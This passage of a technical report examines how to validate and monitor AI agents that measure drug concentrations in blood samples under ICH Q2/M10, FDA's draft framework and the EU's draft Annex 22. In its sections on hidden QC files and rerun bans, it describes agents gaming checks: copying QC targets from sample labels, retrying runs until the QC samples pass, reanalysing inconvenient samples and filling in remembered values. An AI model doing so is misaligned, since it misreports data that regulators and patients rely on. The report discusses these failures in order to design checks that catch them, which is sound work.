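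Validation also suits the timing of a drug study better, because it would find a systematic error before the agent reported its first concentration. It can use the study's own drug, instrument and concentration range.

Validation also tests different kinds of error separately. A specificity test would check for the peak mistake alone, so a calibration mistake could not hide it the way one did in the proficiency testing scheme for the drug study.

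The analogy's weak point is that Q2 was written for procedures that a laboratory can specify and then follow. A fitted near-infrared model always gives the same output for the same spectrum, but an AI agent may take different steps each time, so the study also has to measure the agent's own variability.

### FDA's draft framework for AI models

FDA has proposed something close to validation for AI. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and AI that only makes internal work more efficient. Its starting concepts draw on an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, not on Q2.

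A company first states the question that the AI model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope, including whether other evidence will contribute to the answer. It uses both to assess the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after their dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks how full vials are from images. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample of vials from each batch,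 which reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium.

The company then writes a plan to establish the model's credibility, which FDA encourages it to discuss with the agency before carrying it out. The plan describes the model, its training data and how the company will evaluate it. The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model. The company should describe the reference method behind the test data and how well that method performs, and give a confidence interval for every performance estimate. If a person reviews the model's output, the evaluation should measure how the person and the model perform together. Riskier models need stricter acceptance criteria and more documentation.

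After carrying out the plan, the company reports the results and any deviations and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or abandon or revise the proposed use.

An agent that produces drug concentrations for a submission to FDA appears to fall within this scope. Suppose the 3,000 blood samples will help determine a drug's dose. If nobody else measures the peaks, the agent's influence is high. A wrong dose could harm patients, so the consequence is high too, and the agent is a high-risk model. If a chemist remeasured every run with conventional software, the agent's influence would fall, and the risk would probably be medium, as with the vials.

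Much of the plan would be difficult for a laboratory that rents a general-purpose model. For high-risk models, FDA may ask for the architecture, parameters and training data, which the maker often keeps secret. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the biotechnology industry group BIO pointed out in its comments on the draft that drug companies often lack full access to their vendors' models. BIO recommended that FDA find ways to obtain what it needs while protecting proprietary information. A laboratory that can't describe such a model will have to rely more heavily on test results.

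### The status of the guidance

FDA listed the guidance as "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and IntuitionLabs, a vendor, still described it as a draft in September. FDA's drug centre has added an AI topic to its list of planned guidance, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, but it is unclear whether that means a final version of this document. Companies are already using AI without final guidance, and RAPS reported more than 800 submissions to the centre involving it.

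Staff changes have added to the uncertainty. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner who had championed AI at the agency had stepped down and that its chief AI officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact in the drug centre, has since moved to industry. She said it was unclear who now led FDA's AI work. A final version may also have a different name, since FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

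FDA has made clear that a company remains responsible for what its AI tools produce. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a warning letter the agency sent in April to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in the validation of its manufacturing process, company representatives allegedly said the AI had not told them validation was required.

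The most substantial later US document is a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which FDA's device centre published in August 2026 and Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) summarises. The centre suggests that exhaustive testing of a fixed set of inputs and outputs may be impractical for such devices. It is considering evaluating their competence instead, much as the medical profession assesses and credentials clinicians, and then confirming it in realistic clinical conditions. The centre asked for comments by 19 October, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper creates no requirements. If the drug centre took the same view, method validation would become one part of a broader assessment.

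European regulators have proposed limits on AI in drug manufacture. RAPS's *DIA* reports that FDA and EMA officials said international collaboration increasingly influences AI policy.

### Validating the agent in the drug study

Neither ICH nor FDA has set numbers of trials or acceptance limits for an agent that measures drug peaks. The design below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. In each trial, the agent analyses the data file for a complete run once, including the calibration standards, with the same tools as in the study.

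| Characteristic | What the laboratory does | Trials | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives the agent 20 new files with known concentrations of 5, 20, 50, 200 and 400 ng/mL | 20 | At each concentration, the 95% confidence interval for mean recovery lies within 95–105%, and no result misses its target by more than 8% |
| Range | Compares the errors at the five concentrations in those 20 files | none extra | The accuracy criterion holds at every concentration, with no trend from low to high |
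| Specificity | Prepares 30 pairs of files that differ only in an interfering peak beside the drug's peak | 60 | The two results in every pair differ by no more than 5% |
| Repeatability | Reruns three files 20 times each, with nothing changed | 60 | Relative standard deviation of at most 2% for each sample, and no result more than 8% from that sample's median |
| Intermediate precision | Runs one file with three wordings of the instructions, on three days and with two model versions, twice for each combination | 36 | Relative standard deviation of at most 3% for each sample, and no result more than 8% from the median |
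| Robustness | Makes eight deliberate changes, such as reordering the samples or adding noise to the signal, and tries each on three files | 24 | No result misses its target by more than 8% |

An agent that made both the peak mistake and the calibration mistake would miss both the accuracy and specificity limits in this study. Its recovery in samples without the breakdown product is about 91%, which is too low, and adding the breakdown product changes its result by about 20%, which is too much. A strict proficiency test would also catch this agent, but the laboratory can see from these two failures which parts of the analysis to repair.

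The design has 200 trials, over three times as many runs as the study itself. Nine determinations can be enough in chemistry because the results of a well-controlled method usually scatter smoothly around their mean. An agent might handle most runs perfectly and occasionally discard a calibration standard. If it does so independently in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once in n trials is:

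1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nine trials would have a 14% chance of revealing a mistake that occurs in one run in 60, and 200 trials would have about a 97% chance, assuming the mistake is equally likely in every trial and large enough to breach a limit. Even if none of the 200 trials failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or roughly one bad run in the study.

Some accuracy files should contain concentrations in an order that no real patient would produce, to catch an agent that fills in values from prior knowledge, as some did in the *OmicsBench* tasks. The laboratory could set the reference values the same way the proficiency testing scheme does.

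The laboratory also has to validate the pipeline on different files from the ones used to develop it. People usually write an agent's instructions by trying them and rewriting them to fix the mistakes, which resembles the internal testing of a multivariate model. If the average error is 2% on the development files and 6% on new files, the instructions probably fit the development files too closely. If the agent fails the validation and the laboratory rewrites the instructions, those validation files become development data and the next attempt needs new ones. Validation files should also be unpublished, as in proficiency testing.

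Intermediate precision should include only variation that the laboratory intends to allow in routine use. If analysts write their own instructions for each run, it should include differences in wording, just as it includes differences between analysts. If the laboratory fixes the instructions, a new wording is a deliberate change and should be tested under robustness. Likewise, a laboratory that uses one fixed version of the model has no reason to test two, but it may need to revalidate the method if it later changes versions.

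Under FDA's draft, if a chemist reviews the agent's results before the laboratory reports them, the study would evaluate the agent and chemist together. The chemist would then have to review the trials too, which at 200 runs could cost far more than the computing. A laboratory might have the chemist review only some of the trials and test the agent alone in the rest, but it would then know less about how often the chemist catches mistakes.

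A laboratory might not need to run the full study for every drug. ICH allows abbreviated validation, with a scientific justification, when a company uses an established procedure, without significant changes, on a new product. A laboratory that had validated its agent on several similar drugs could also argue for abbreviated validation, but it would still need new specificity tests, because each drug has its own breakdown products and neighbouring peaks.

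## The case for checks in every run, as in drug-concentration studies

Even after 200 clean validation trials for the drug study, the agent could still spoil one of the 60 runs that follow, because of a rare mistake that didn't appear during validation or because something has changed since. Methods for measuring drugs in blood have the same weakness, since the chemistry can go wrong on any day. The bioanalytical rules therefore require validation first, then samples with known answers in every run, and then a repeat analysis of some of the real samples.

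ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), known as M10, contains these rules. It applies when measurements of a drug in blood, other body fluids or tissues, from animal studies or clinical trials, will support a regulator's decision. It took effect in the European Union in January 2023, according to EMA's *ICH guideline M10 on bioanalytical method validation and study sample analysis* (2023).

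The validation resembles the one in Q2, except that the laboratory tests the method in the study's own matrix. It spikes blank blood (adds a known amount of the drug) at four concentrations, and measures each at least five times per run, in at least three runs over two or more days. The average must lie within 15% of the target, and the coefficient of variation (CV, also called the relative standard deviation) may not exceed 15%. Both limits widen to 20% at the lowest concentration. These limits would be too loose for testing tablets, but blood contains far less of the drug and far more of other substances.

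### One run from start to finish

In the drug study, each run would contain a blank, a zero sample, eight calibration standards, six QC samples and the 50 study samples. M10 requires standards at six or more concentrations. It also requires two QC samples at each of three concentrations (low, medium and high), or a total equal to 5% of the number of study samples if that is more. The 5% rule only matters for runs of more than 120 study samples.

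The blank is blood without the drug or the internal standard, and it shows whether the blood itself gives a signal where the drug's peak should be. The zero sample is blood with only the internal standard. It shows whether the internal standard, or an impurity in it, adds to the drug's signal.

The agent then fits the calibration line, R = a + bC, and uses it to calculate each standard's concentration from its signal. Each result must be within 15% of the amount the laboratory added, or 20% for the lowest standard. If a is 0, b is 0.02 and the standard at 100 nanograms per millilitre gives a ratio of 2.40, the calculated concentration is 120. That is 20% too high, so the agent drops the standard and refits the line. At least three-quarters of the standards must pass, and they must cover at least six concentrations, so a run with eight standards can drop two.

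This gives the laboratory a rule that an agent may discard a calibration standard only if the standard missed its limit. A few lines of code can check that.

The laboratory normally makes the QC samples from a different stock solution than the standards, because a weighing mistake in a shared solution would affect both equally and go unnoticed. It spreads the QC samples through the run so that every study sample falls between two of them, which helps to show drift. At least two-thirds of all QC samples, and at least half at each concentration, must be within 15% of their targets.

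Here are two invented runs, with concentrations in nanograms per millilitre:

| QC sample | Target | Acceptable range | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, first | 15 | 12.75–17.25 | 16.1 | 18.0 (fail) |
| Low, second | 15 | 12.75–17.25 | 18.0 (fail) | 18.4 (fail) |
| Medium, first | 150 | 127.5–172.5 | 141 | 141 |
| Medium, second | 150 | 127.5–172.5 | 158 | 158 |
| High, first | 320 | 272–368 | 335 | 335 |
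| High, second | 320 | 272–368 | 262 (fail) | 301 |
| Outcome | | | accept | reject |

Four of the six QC samples pass in each run. The laboratory accepts run A but rejects run B because both of run B's low-concentration samples fail, so the laboratory has no assurance about that run's results at low concentrations.

When a run is rejected, the laboratory has to prepare all 50 study samples again from the stored blood, including those that look fine. It may run the already prepared samples through the instrument again if it finds a technical cause for the failure, such as a broken pump, but not merely because the QC samples failed.

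The rules can also require a laboratory to reject samples whose own controls passed. Training slides from ICH (2024) describe a run of two batches, each with eight QC samples. In the first batch, both samples at one of the middle concentrations fail, so the laboratory rejects that batch. Every QC sample in the second batch passes, but the calibration standards were all in the first, so the second batch has no valid calibration line and the whole run fails.

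After the last run, the laboratory averages the QC results from all the accepted runs. If the average error or the scatter at any concentration exceeds 15%, it must investigate, and in a bioequivalence study it may have the data rejected.

M10 has wider limits for binding assays, which measure a drug by how much of it sticks to an antibody or a similar molecule and which laboratories mostly use for large protein drugs. QC samples in these assays may miss by up to 20%. *Quantitative Bioanalytical Methods Validation and Implementation* (Viswanathan, Bansal and colleagues, 2007), the report of a 2006 workshop that FDA held with a society of pharmaceutical scientists, describes how the chromatography limits of 15% and 20% came into use before LC–MS was routine. By 2006 assays had become more precise, yet 89% of the chromatography laboratories that answered the workshop's survey still used the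 old limits. The 15% limit is therefore largely a convention, and there is no particular reason to think it is right for an AI agent.

### What an analyst may not do after seeing a result

M10 also limits how an analyst can improve a result after the fact. The laboratory must decide in advance how it will draw the edges of a peak. If someone redraws a peak, the laboratory keeps both versions and reports the reason. Viswanathan and colleagues add that laboratories must not switch off the electronic record of these changes.

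In a bioequivalence study, the laboratory may not reanalyse a sample just because its concentration doesn't fit the expected rise and fall of the drug. Doing so would bias the study, since only surprising values would be reanalysed. An agent could easily break this rule, for example by noticing that a volunteer's six-hour value is higher than the four-hour value, then going back to the six-hour peak and finding a reason to trim it. It is probably safest to withhold the volunteer and time of each sample, because the agent doesn't need them to measure a peak.

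The laboratory also has to monitor the internal standard's signal in the study samples, which is one of the few checks in M10 that use real samples in every run. In one of ICH's training examples, the signal was steady within each group of samples but averaged 36.2% lower in the study samples than in the standards and QC samples. ICH calls this a major issue that the laboratory must resolve before accepting the data. The QC samples in such a run could all pass, because the problem affects only the study samples.

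### Why passing the QC samples was not enough

Spiked samples are only an imitation of blood from someone who has taken the drug. Viswanathan and colleagues list several ways in which the two can differ. The body turns the drug into other compounds, called metabolites, and some of these can turn back into the drug while the sample waits for analysis. The drug may bind to proteins differently in a patient's blood, or spread unevenly through the sample. Other substances in the blood can also weaken or strengthen the drug's signal in the mass spectrometer, an effect that they express as a ratio:

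matrix factor = (peak response with matrix present) / (peak response without it)

A factor of 0.6 means that the blood suppressed 40% of the signal. A constant factor does little harm, because the calibration standards share it. It causes errors when it varies from person to person and the internal standard doesn't vary with it. FDA also lists instability of the drug itself as a cause of results that don't repeat.

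FDA had seen original and repeat results disagree in numerous submissions and raised the matter with the industry. The 2006 workshop recommended that laboratories analyse some real samples a second time. Schütz and Ohlbe (2007) recall in *Incurred Sample Re-analysis*, a discussion on a bioequivalence forum, that Canada had required laboratories to repeat 15% of samples for many years before dropping the requirement in 2003.

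*Strategies for Developing Sensitive and Automated LC-MS/MS Assays of a Pharmaceutical Compound* describes a whole-blood method used in a four-week toxicity study in rats. The method worked very well on the spiked standards and QC samples. When the laboratory repeated 24 of the rats' own samples, 19 of the results for the drug were within 20% of the original, which met the usual acceptance rule. But the differences ran from −9.1% to +40.9%, while those for the drug's metabolite in the same samples ran only from −1.9% to +12.1%. The lopsided spread for the drug suggests that something was happening to it in the rats' own samples that didn't happen in the spiked ones.

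### How incurred sample reanalysis works

The 2006 workshop left the number of repeats to the analyst. M10 sets a minimum of 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, so a study of 3,000 samples needs 100 + 100 = 200 repeats. M10 requires incurred sample reanalysis (ISR) in all pivotal bioequivalence studies, in the first clinical trial in people, and in certain other trials, such as the first trial in patients with poor liver or kidney function.

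The laboratory repeats the whole analysis with the same method, in a different run on a different day. It should choose samples from around the drug's highest concentration and from the later phase, when the body is clearing the drug. For each pair it calculates:

% difference = (repeat value − initial value) / (mean of the two) × 100

The formula divides by the mean because neither value is more likely to be correct. If the first result was 50 and the repeat is 60, the difference is 10/55, or 18.2%. If the repeat is 40, the difference is −10/45, or −22.2%. At least two-thirds of the pairs must differ by no more than 20%, or 30% for binding assays. In the drug study, at least 134 of the 200 pairs would have to meet this limit.

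The repeats are evidence about the method and never replace the original results. A single pair that differs greatly doesn't oblige the laboratory to do anything. If the test as a whole fails, the laboratory has to look for the cause, and FDA's *M10 Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis Questions and Answers* (2024) recommends that it examine the entire process, including how staff handled the samples. Even when the test passes, the laboratory should be concerned if every repeat from one volunteer or one run disagrees with the original result.

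Many studies pass easily. *Development and Validation of a Highly Sensitive LC–MS/MS Method for the Precise Quantification of Sitagliptin in Human Plasma*, a recent study of the diabetes drug sitagliptin, repeated 62 of 611 samples, and all 62 met the limit.

### What agreement between repeats can prove

Suppose the errors in the two measurements are independent and follow a normal distribution. The share of pairs that agree within 20% is then:

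share agreeing = 2Φ(20 / (√2 × CV)) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and CV is the method's coefficient of variation in per cent. A CV of 10% gives 84% agreement and a CV of 15% gives 65%. The pass mark of two-thirds corresponds to a CV of about 14.6%. The test is therefore about as strict as the precision limit in the original validation, but it uses real samples.

The test can't detect a stable bias. An agent that always makes the peak mistake reports 60 for a true 50 both times, so the difference is zero. The QC samples don't reveal it either, because the laboratory spiked them with the drug but not with the breakdown product that causes the mistake.

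The calibration mistake also passes the checks. A slope 10% too steep makes the QC samples read 9% low, well inside the 15% limit. If the agent makes the mistake in one run but not in the repeat, the two values differ by less than 10%, which counts as agreement. An agent that made either mistake throughout the study could pass every check M10 requires after validation. Validation should catch the peak mistake if the laboratory knows about the breakdown product by then, but according to M10, laboratories often don't know early in a drug's development how the body will break it down.

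Viswanathan and colleagues wanted laboratories to assess accuracy as well as reproducibility in real samples, and admitted that accuracy is harder to assess.

### How many samples to repeat

Rudzki, Biecek and Kaza (2019) argue in *Incurred Sample Reanalysis* that it makes little statistical sense for a percentage rule to require more repeats in large studies than in small ones. They compare the test to drawing balls from an urn to find out whether at least two-thirds of the balls in it are green. How much you learn depends mainly on how many balls you draw, and hardly at all on how many are in the urn.

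Say that a study has N samples, and that K of them would agree with their repeats if the laboratory repeated every one. The laboratory repeats n and passes if at least m pairs agree. Because it never repeats the same sample twice, the number of agreeing pairs follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(pass) = Σ C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n), summed over k from m to n

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The model needs no assumptions about the method's bias or precision, because K already reflects both.

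The table gives some of their results. Each cell shows how many of the study's pairs would have to agree, if the laboratory repeated them all, for the study to have a 5% chance of passing, and how many for it to have an 80% chance.

| Study samples | Repeats under the percentage rule | Agreement needed for a 5% / 80% chance | Agreement needed with 30 repeats for a 5% / 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
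| 100 | 10 | 40.5% / 75.5% | 55.4% / 73.5% |
| 500 | 50 | 56.0% / 72.1% | 53.8% / 74.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 58.8% / 70.2% | 53.7% / 74.9% |
| 5,000 | 300 | 62.3% / 69.1% | 53.5% / 74.9% |

Under the percentage rule, larger studies need more repeats, so a poor method can pass in a small study, while a large study tests it much more strictly. With a fixed number of repeats, a method's chance of passing barely changes with study size. Rudzki and colleagues suggest 30 repeats, the smallest number they tried that would nearly always fail a method with 50% agreement and usually pass one with 75%.

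Their argument for equal treatment is sound, but their proposal weakens the test in large studies. On their model, a method with 60% agreement in a study of 3,000 samples would pass about 18% of the time with 30 repeats and about 2% of the time with 200. They concede that fewer repeats mean fewer chances to find a problem, and they call 30 an example, not a final solution. M10, which ICH was drafting when they wrote, kept the percentage rule.

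For an AI agent, the number of repeats needed depends on what the laboratory is looking for. Thirty repeats might be enough to show that the agent is generally consistent, but they would be a poor way to find occasional mistakes. If the agent had badly misread ten of the 3,000 samples, 200 random repeats would have about a 50% chance of including at least one, and 30 repeats about a 10% chance.

### Why checks in every run might suit an AI pipeline

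The best argument for the M10 approach is that, unlike the Q2 analogy, it doesn't assume the agent behaves the same way each time. QC samples in the 40th run test what the agent did in that run, even if the model's maker has changed something since the first run without telling anyone.

Checking every run also means that a failure puts only 50 results in doubt, whereas a failed proficiency test raises doubts about months of earlier results. The approach suits analyses where known answers are easy to make. A laboratory can add a weighed amount of a drug to blank blood whenever it likes, but many analyses that people give to AI have no equivalent.

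The scheme below adapts M10 to the agent in the drug study. The adaptation has no standing with regulators, and its numbers are invented.

### QC files hidden in the 60 runs

The laboratory already makes six QC samples for each run, so the agent receives their data files. M10 doesn't require laboratories to conceal QC samples from the analyst, but if the sample list reads "QC high, 320", an agent can report 320 without measuring anything. The agent should therefore receive the QC files under ordinary sample numbers. It needs the concentrations of the calibration standards to fit its line, but a separate program can hold the QC targets and decide whether the run passes.

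Plain numbering may not be enough to hide the check samples. If every run contains two samples near 15, two near 150 and two near 320, an agent with a memory of earlier runs could learn the pattern. M10 allows the concentrations to vary, provided the low sample is within three times the lowest standard, the middle one is around 30–50% of the calibration range and the high one is at least 75% of the highest standard.

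The laboratory should also add two QC samples that contain the breakdown product. These would catch the peak mistake in the first run, because both would read 20% high and fail. Since they count as their own level, the run would fail the rule that at least half the QC samples at each level must pass, even though the other six passed.

The calibration mistake would still pass the 15% limit, which has to allow for errors in the chemistry too. The laboratory can separate those from the agent's errors by also running a conventional script on the QC files. If both the script and the agent read a sample 18% high, the chemistry is probably at fault, but if only the agent does, the error is probably the agent's. Because both read the same data, the limit on the difference between their results can be tighter, say 5%, as with the proficiency testing files. The calibration mistake would then show up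 in every run where it occurred, because the script would keep the standard that the agent had discarded.

AI-run analyses need an equivalent of the ban on reinjecting a run because its QC samples failed. The ban matters more for an agent because retrying takes one click, whereas putting samples through a mass spectrometer again takes hours. An agent with a 30% chance of producing a passing set of QC results would have a 66% chance of producing at least one in three attempts. When a run fails without an identified cause, a chemist or a different pipeline should analyse it. The laboratory would need more blood only if the chemistry was the problem.

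M10's acceptance rule is poorly suited to catching mistakes that affect only a few samples. If the agent swapped the results of two of the 58 unlabelled files, the swap would involve at least one QC file only about a quarter of the time. Even then, one miss out of eight would not reject the run, because the rule allows a few misses for normal scatter. A miss that doesn't also appear in the script's results is not normal scatter, and the laboratory should investigate every one. Larger mix-ups are easier to catch. If the agent shifted every result down by one row, most of the QC samples would miss their targets and the run would fail.

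### A second analysis of 200 real samples

For the 200 repeats, the laboratory can choose between three designs, and they answer different questions. Here the agent has read a true 50 as 60:

| Design | Second result | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh extraction from the stored blood, read by the same agent (as in M10) | 60 | Instability, uneven samples, scatter in the chemistry or the agent | Any mistake the agent makes every time |
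| Same data file, same agent | 60 | The agent's own scatter | Steady mistakes, and everything in the chemistry |
| Same data file, read by a chemist with conventional software | 50 | Steady mistakes that the chemist doesn't share | Everything in the chemistry |

The study would need the M10 design anyway if it were, for example, a pivotal bioequivalence study. The chemist's reading is the most useful for checking the agent. Liu and colleagues in Toronto checked their agent's peak areas in a similar way. M10 has a related procedure, cross validation, for studies that use data from two methods or two laboratories. Both measure the same QC samples at least three times, along with 30 or more study samples, and the laboratory examines the differences for bias. A common tool is the Bland–Altman plot, which shows each pair's difference against its average.

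The ISR limits would be far too loose for this comparison. Suppose 60 of the 200 samples contain the breakdown product, and in those pairs the agent reads 60 and the chemist 50. The difference is 18.2%, so every pair passes at 20%. If the laboratory tightened the limit to 5%, those 60 pairs would fail, but the test would still pass because the other 140 pairs, or 70%, exceed the required two-thirds. Allowing one pair in three to disagree makes sense when the chemistry is done twice, but for two readings of the same file the laboratory might require 95% of the pairs to agree within 5% and investigate each of the rest. On a Bland–Altman plot, the 60 pairs would form a cluster well away from the others.

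The chemist should read the files without seeing the agent's answers, starting with the first runs. If the agent makes a consistent error, finding it after run 3 prevents 57 more runs of bad data. The laboratory should take three or four of the 200 samples from each of the 60 runs, because a purely random choice could miss a run.

### Counting the checks

The fresh repeats would fill four extra runs of 50, each with its own standards and QC samples, which makes 64 runs in all.

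| Measurement | Per run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks and zero samples | 2 | 128 |
| Calibration standards | 8 | 512 |
| Ordinary QC samples | 6 | 384 |
| QC samples with the breakdown product | 2 | 128 |
| Repeats of study samples | 50, in the four extra runs | 200 |
| Total | | 1,352 |

The laboratory would make 1,352 measurements to support 3,000 results, or 45 for every 100. M10 would require most of these even if a chemist read every peak. The checks added because of the agent are the 128 QC samples with the breakdown product, the script's reading of the QC files and the chemist's reading of 200 study files. Only the 128 samples need extra laboratory work, and the chemist's reading takes the most skilled time.

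## The case that these regimes do not fit AI pipelines

The drug study is nearly ideal for laboratory-style testing, because test cases with known answers are easy to make and the task repeats 60 times. An open-ended analysis is much harder to test. Suppose the company gives an agent the whole dataset after the trial (concentrations, ages, weights, other medicines, side effects) and asks why some volunteers became dizzy. The agent may compare groups, fit models, drop doubtful records and follow whatever looks promising. Nobody knows the answer in advance, and the next trial will raise a different question. Some objections that hardly matter for the drug study are serious for this open-ended analysis.

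### A method without a fixed procedure

A laboratory that has validated a method for testing tablets has evidence about every later tablet in the method's range, because it will test each one the same way. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input and may change its steps from one run to the next, so 200 good trials are evidence only about the sequences of steps it used in those trials.

European drug inspectors have put this objection into a draft rule. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, published in July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the European rules for good manufacturing practice (GMP), which govern how companies make and test medicines. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the European Medicines Agency's working group of inspectors drafted the text with PIC/S, a scheme through which the inspectorates of many countries cooperate.

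The draft covers critical uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows models trained on data in these uses only if they are static (they don't keep learning in use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). It explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models. Companies could still use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

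The annex would therefore appear to bar an agent from measuring the drug content of tablets before release. It does not cover the 3,000 blood samples, because it governs manufacture and not clinical studies, but the inspectors' reasoning would apply equally to them.

The draft's requirements for the models it allows resemble the multivariate validation in Q2. The company must describe the inputs it expects, including rare ones, and set its acceptance criteria before testing. It must keep the test data away from the developers, and an employee who may have seen those data can help train the model only alongside a colleague who has not. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a laboratory that wanted to replace its chemists' peak measurements would first have to find out how often the chemists get them wrong.

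Determinism provides less assurance than the draft implies. A deterministic model that makes the peak mistake will make it every time. No two blood samples produce identical files, so a guarantee of identical outputs for identical inputs doesn't show how the model will treat the next sample. The main benefit of determinism is that an investigator can rerun a failed file and see the same failure. Human analysts aren't deterministic either, and validation under Q2 accounts for that by measuring the variation between them.

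The missing range is a bigger problem, and how big depends on the task. In the drug study, ordinary software can reject any file that isn't an LC–MS trace of the expected kind, and the agent has few choices. Under M10, it can drop at most two of eight calibration standards, which leaves 37 possible sets, and the 15% limit largely determines which one it should use. The objection holds for the exploratory analysis, where ten decisions with three reasonable options each would give 59,049 routes, and nobody could list the decisions beforehand.

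### What became of the draft

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari's column *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* in Pharmaceutical Online. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the drafters to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical work where a company can justify them based on risk. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees, and suggested that EMA consider a graduated model like FDA's.

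ISPE represents an industry that wants to use these tools, but its point about degrees of risk is still a good one. If a chemist always remeasures an agent's tablet results, the agent is probably less dangerous than a static model that works alone, yet the draft could bar the agent and allow the static model.

The drafters have taken the comments seriously. In O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by whether it is deterministic. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists the questions EMA put to experts. These include how to validate models that change, how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag bad output) can catch fabricated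 data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns the first topic, regulatory pathways for such models, to a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation.

The annex is not yet final. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending the final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and EMA's minutes of a June meeting (2026) put publication in early 2027. Bhandari's column of 4 November 2026 still describes the annex as a consultation draft. The exclusion of generative AI is therefore a proposal, and its drafters may drop it.

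### Questions with no single true value

Some analyses have no single right answer to grade against, even in routine laboratory medicine. Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues warn in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine* that results from different instruments may not be equivalent even in the same units. Laboratories report D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, in two kinds of unit that differ about twofold, and converting between them reliably requires knowing which assay produced the number. The warning is for people who train AI on laboratory data and is not an argument against testing, but it shows that the correct value can depend on the method.

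The difficulty grows as an analysis moves away from the measurement. In the drug study, an analyst will use the concentrations to calculate the drug's half-life, the time its level in the blood takes to halve once the body is steadily clearing it. The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last few concentrations and divides ln 2 by the steepness of the line. Suppose one volunteer's concentrations at 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours are 120, 50, 20, 8 and 4 nanograms per millilitre.

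| Points used | Half-life (hours) |
|---|---|
| Last five | 14.4 |
| Last four | 17.1 |
| Last three | 20.7 |

The longest half-life is 44% longer than the shortest, even if all five concentrations are exactly right. An analyst could defend more than one of these choices.

The usual reply is to fix the rule in advance, such as always estimating the half-life from the last three points, and grade the agent on whether it follows the rule. M10 similarly requires laboratories to decide beforehand how they will draw the edges of peaks. But grading the agent this way measures compliance with a convention, which may be a poor one. A tester can come closer to measuring accuracy with simulated data, because she chose the half-life used to generate them.

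The exploratory analysis has no rule to fix in advance, but a tester can still learn something about the agent. The tester can shuffle the record of who became dizzy, so that the correct answer is that nothing in the data explains the dizziness. An agent that properly applied a 5% significance threshold would report an explanation in about two of 40 shuffled datasets. If the agent being tested does so in 12, it is finding patterns in noise. The tester can also plant a real effect in simulated data and see whether the agent finds it. Neither test shows whether the agent's explanation of the real dizziness is right, so the objection partly holds for this kind of analysis.

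### When most sites run the same model

Some proficiency testing programmes use the participants' average as the target value. That works if their errors are mostly independent, but sites that run the same AI model are likely to make the same errors. Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with its formal treatment. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures coincide.

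Suppose 20 sites receive the data file for a sample that contains the breakdown product and has a true concentration of 50. Fourteen sites run the same model, which makes the peak mistake and reports 60. The other six use different pipelines and report 50. The average is (14 × 60 + 6 × 50) / 20 = 57. The standard deviation is 4.7, so every result lies within three standard deviations of the average and the programme discards none.

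| How the programme sets the target | Target | Acceptable range at ±8% | 14 sites reporting 60 | 6 sites reporting 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 57 | 52.4–61.6 | pass | fail |
| Weighed amount of drug | 50 | 46.0–54.0 | fail | pass |

With the average as the target, the programme fails the six sites that were right. At a looser limit of 15%, all 20 sites would pass, including those that were wrong. At the 8% limit, the result depends on how many sites run the model. If eight or fewer do, the programme correctly fails them. If nine, ten or eleven do, every site fails. If twelve or more do, the sites with the wrong answer pass and those with the right answer fail. If 19 do, the programme discards the only correct result as an outlier.

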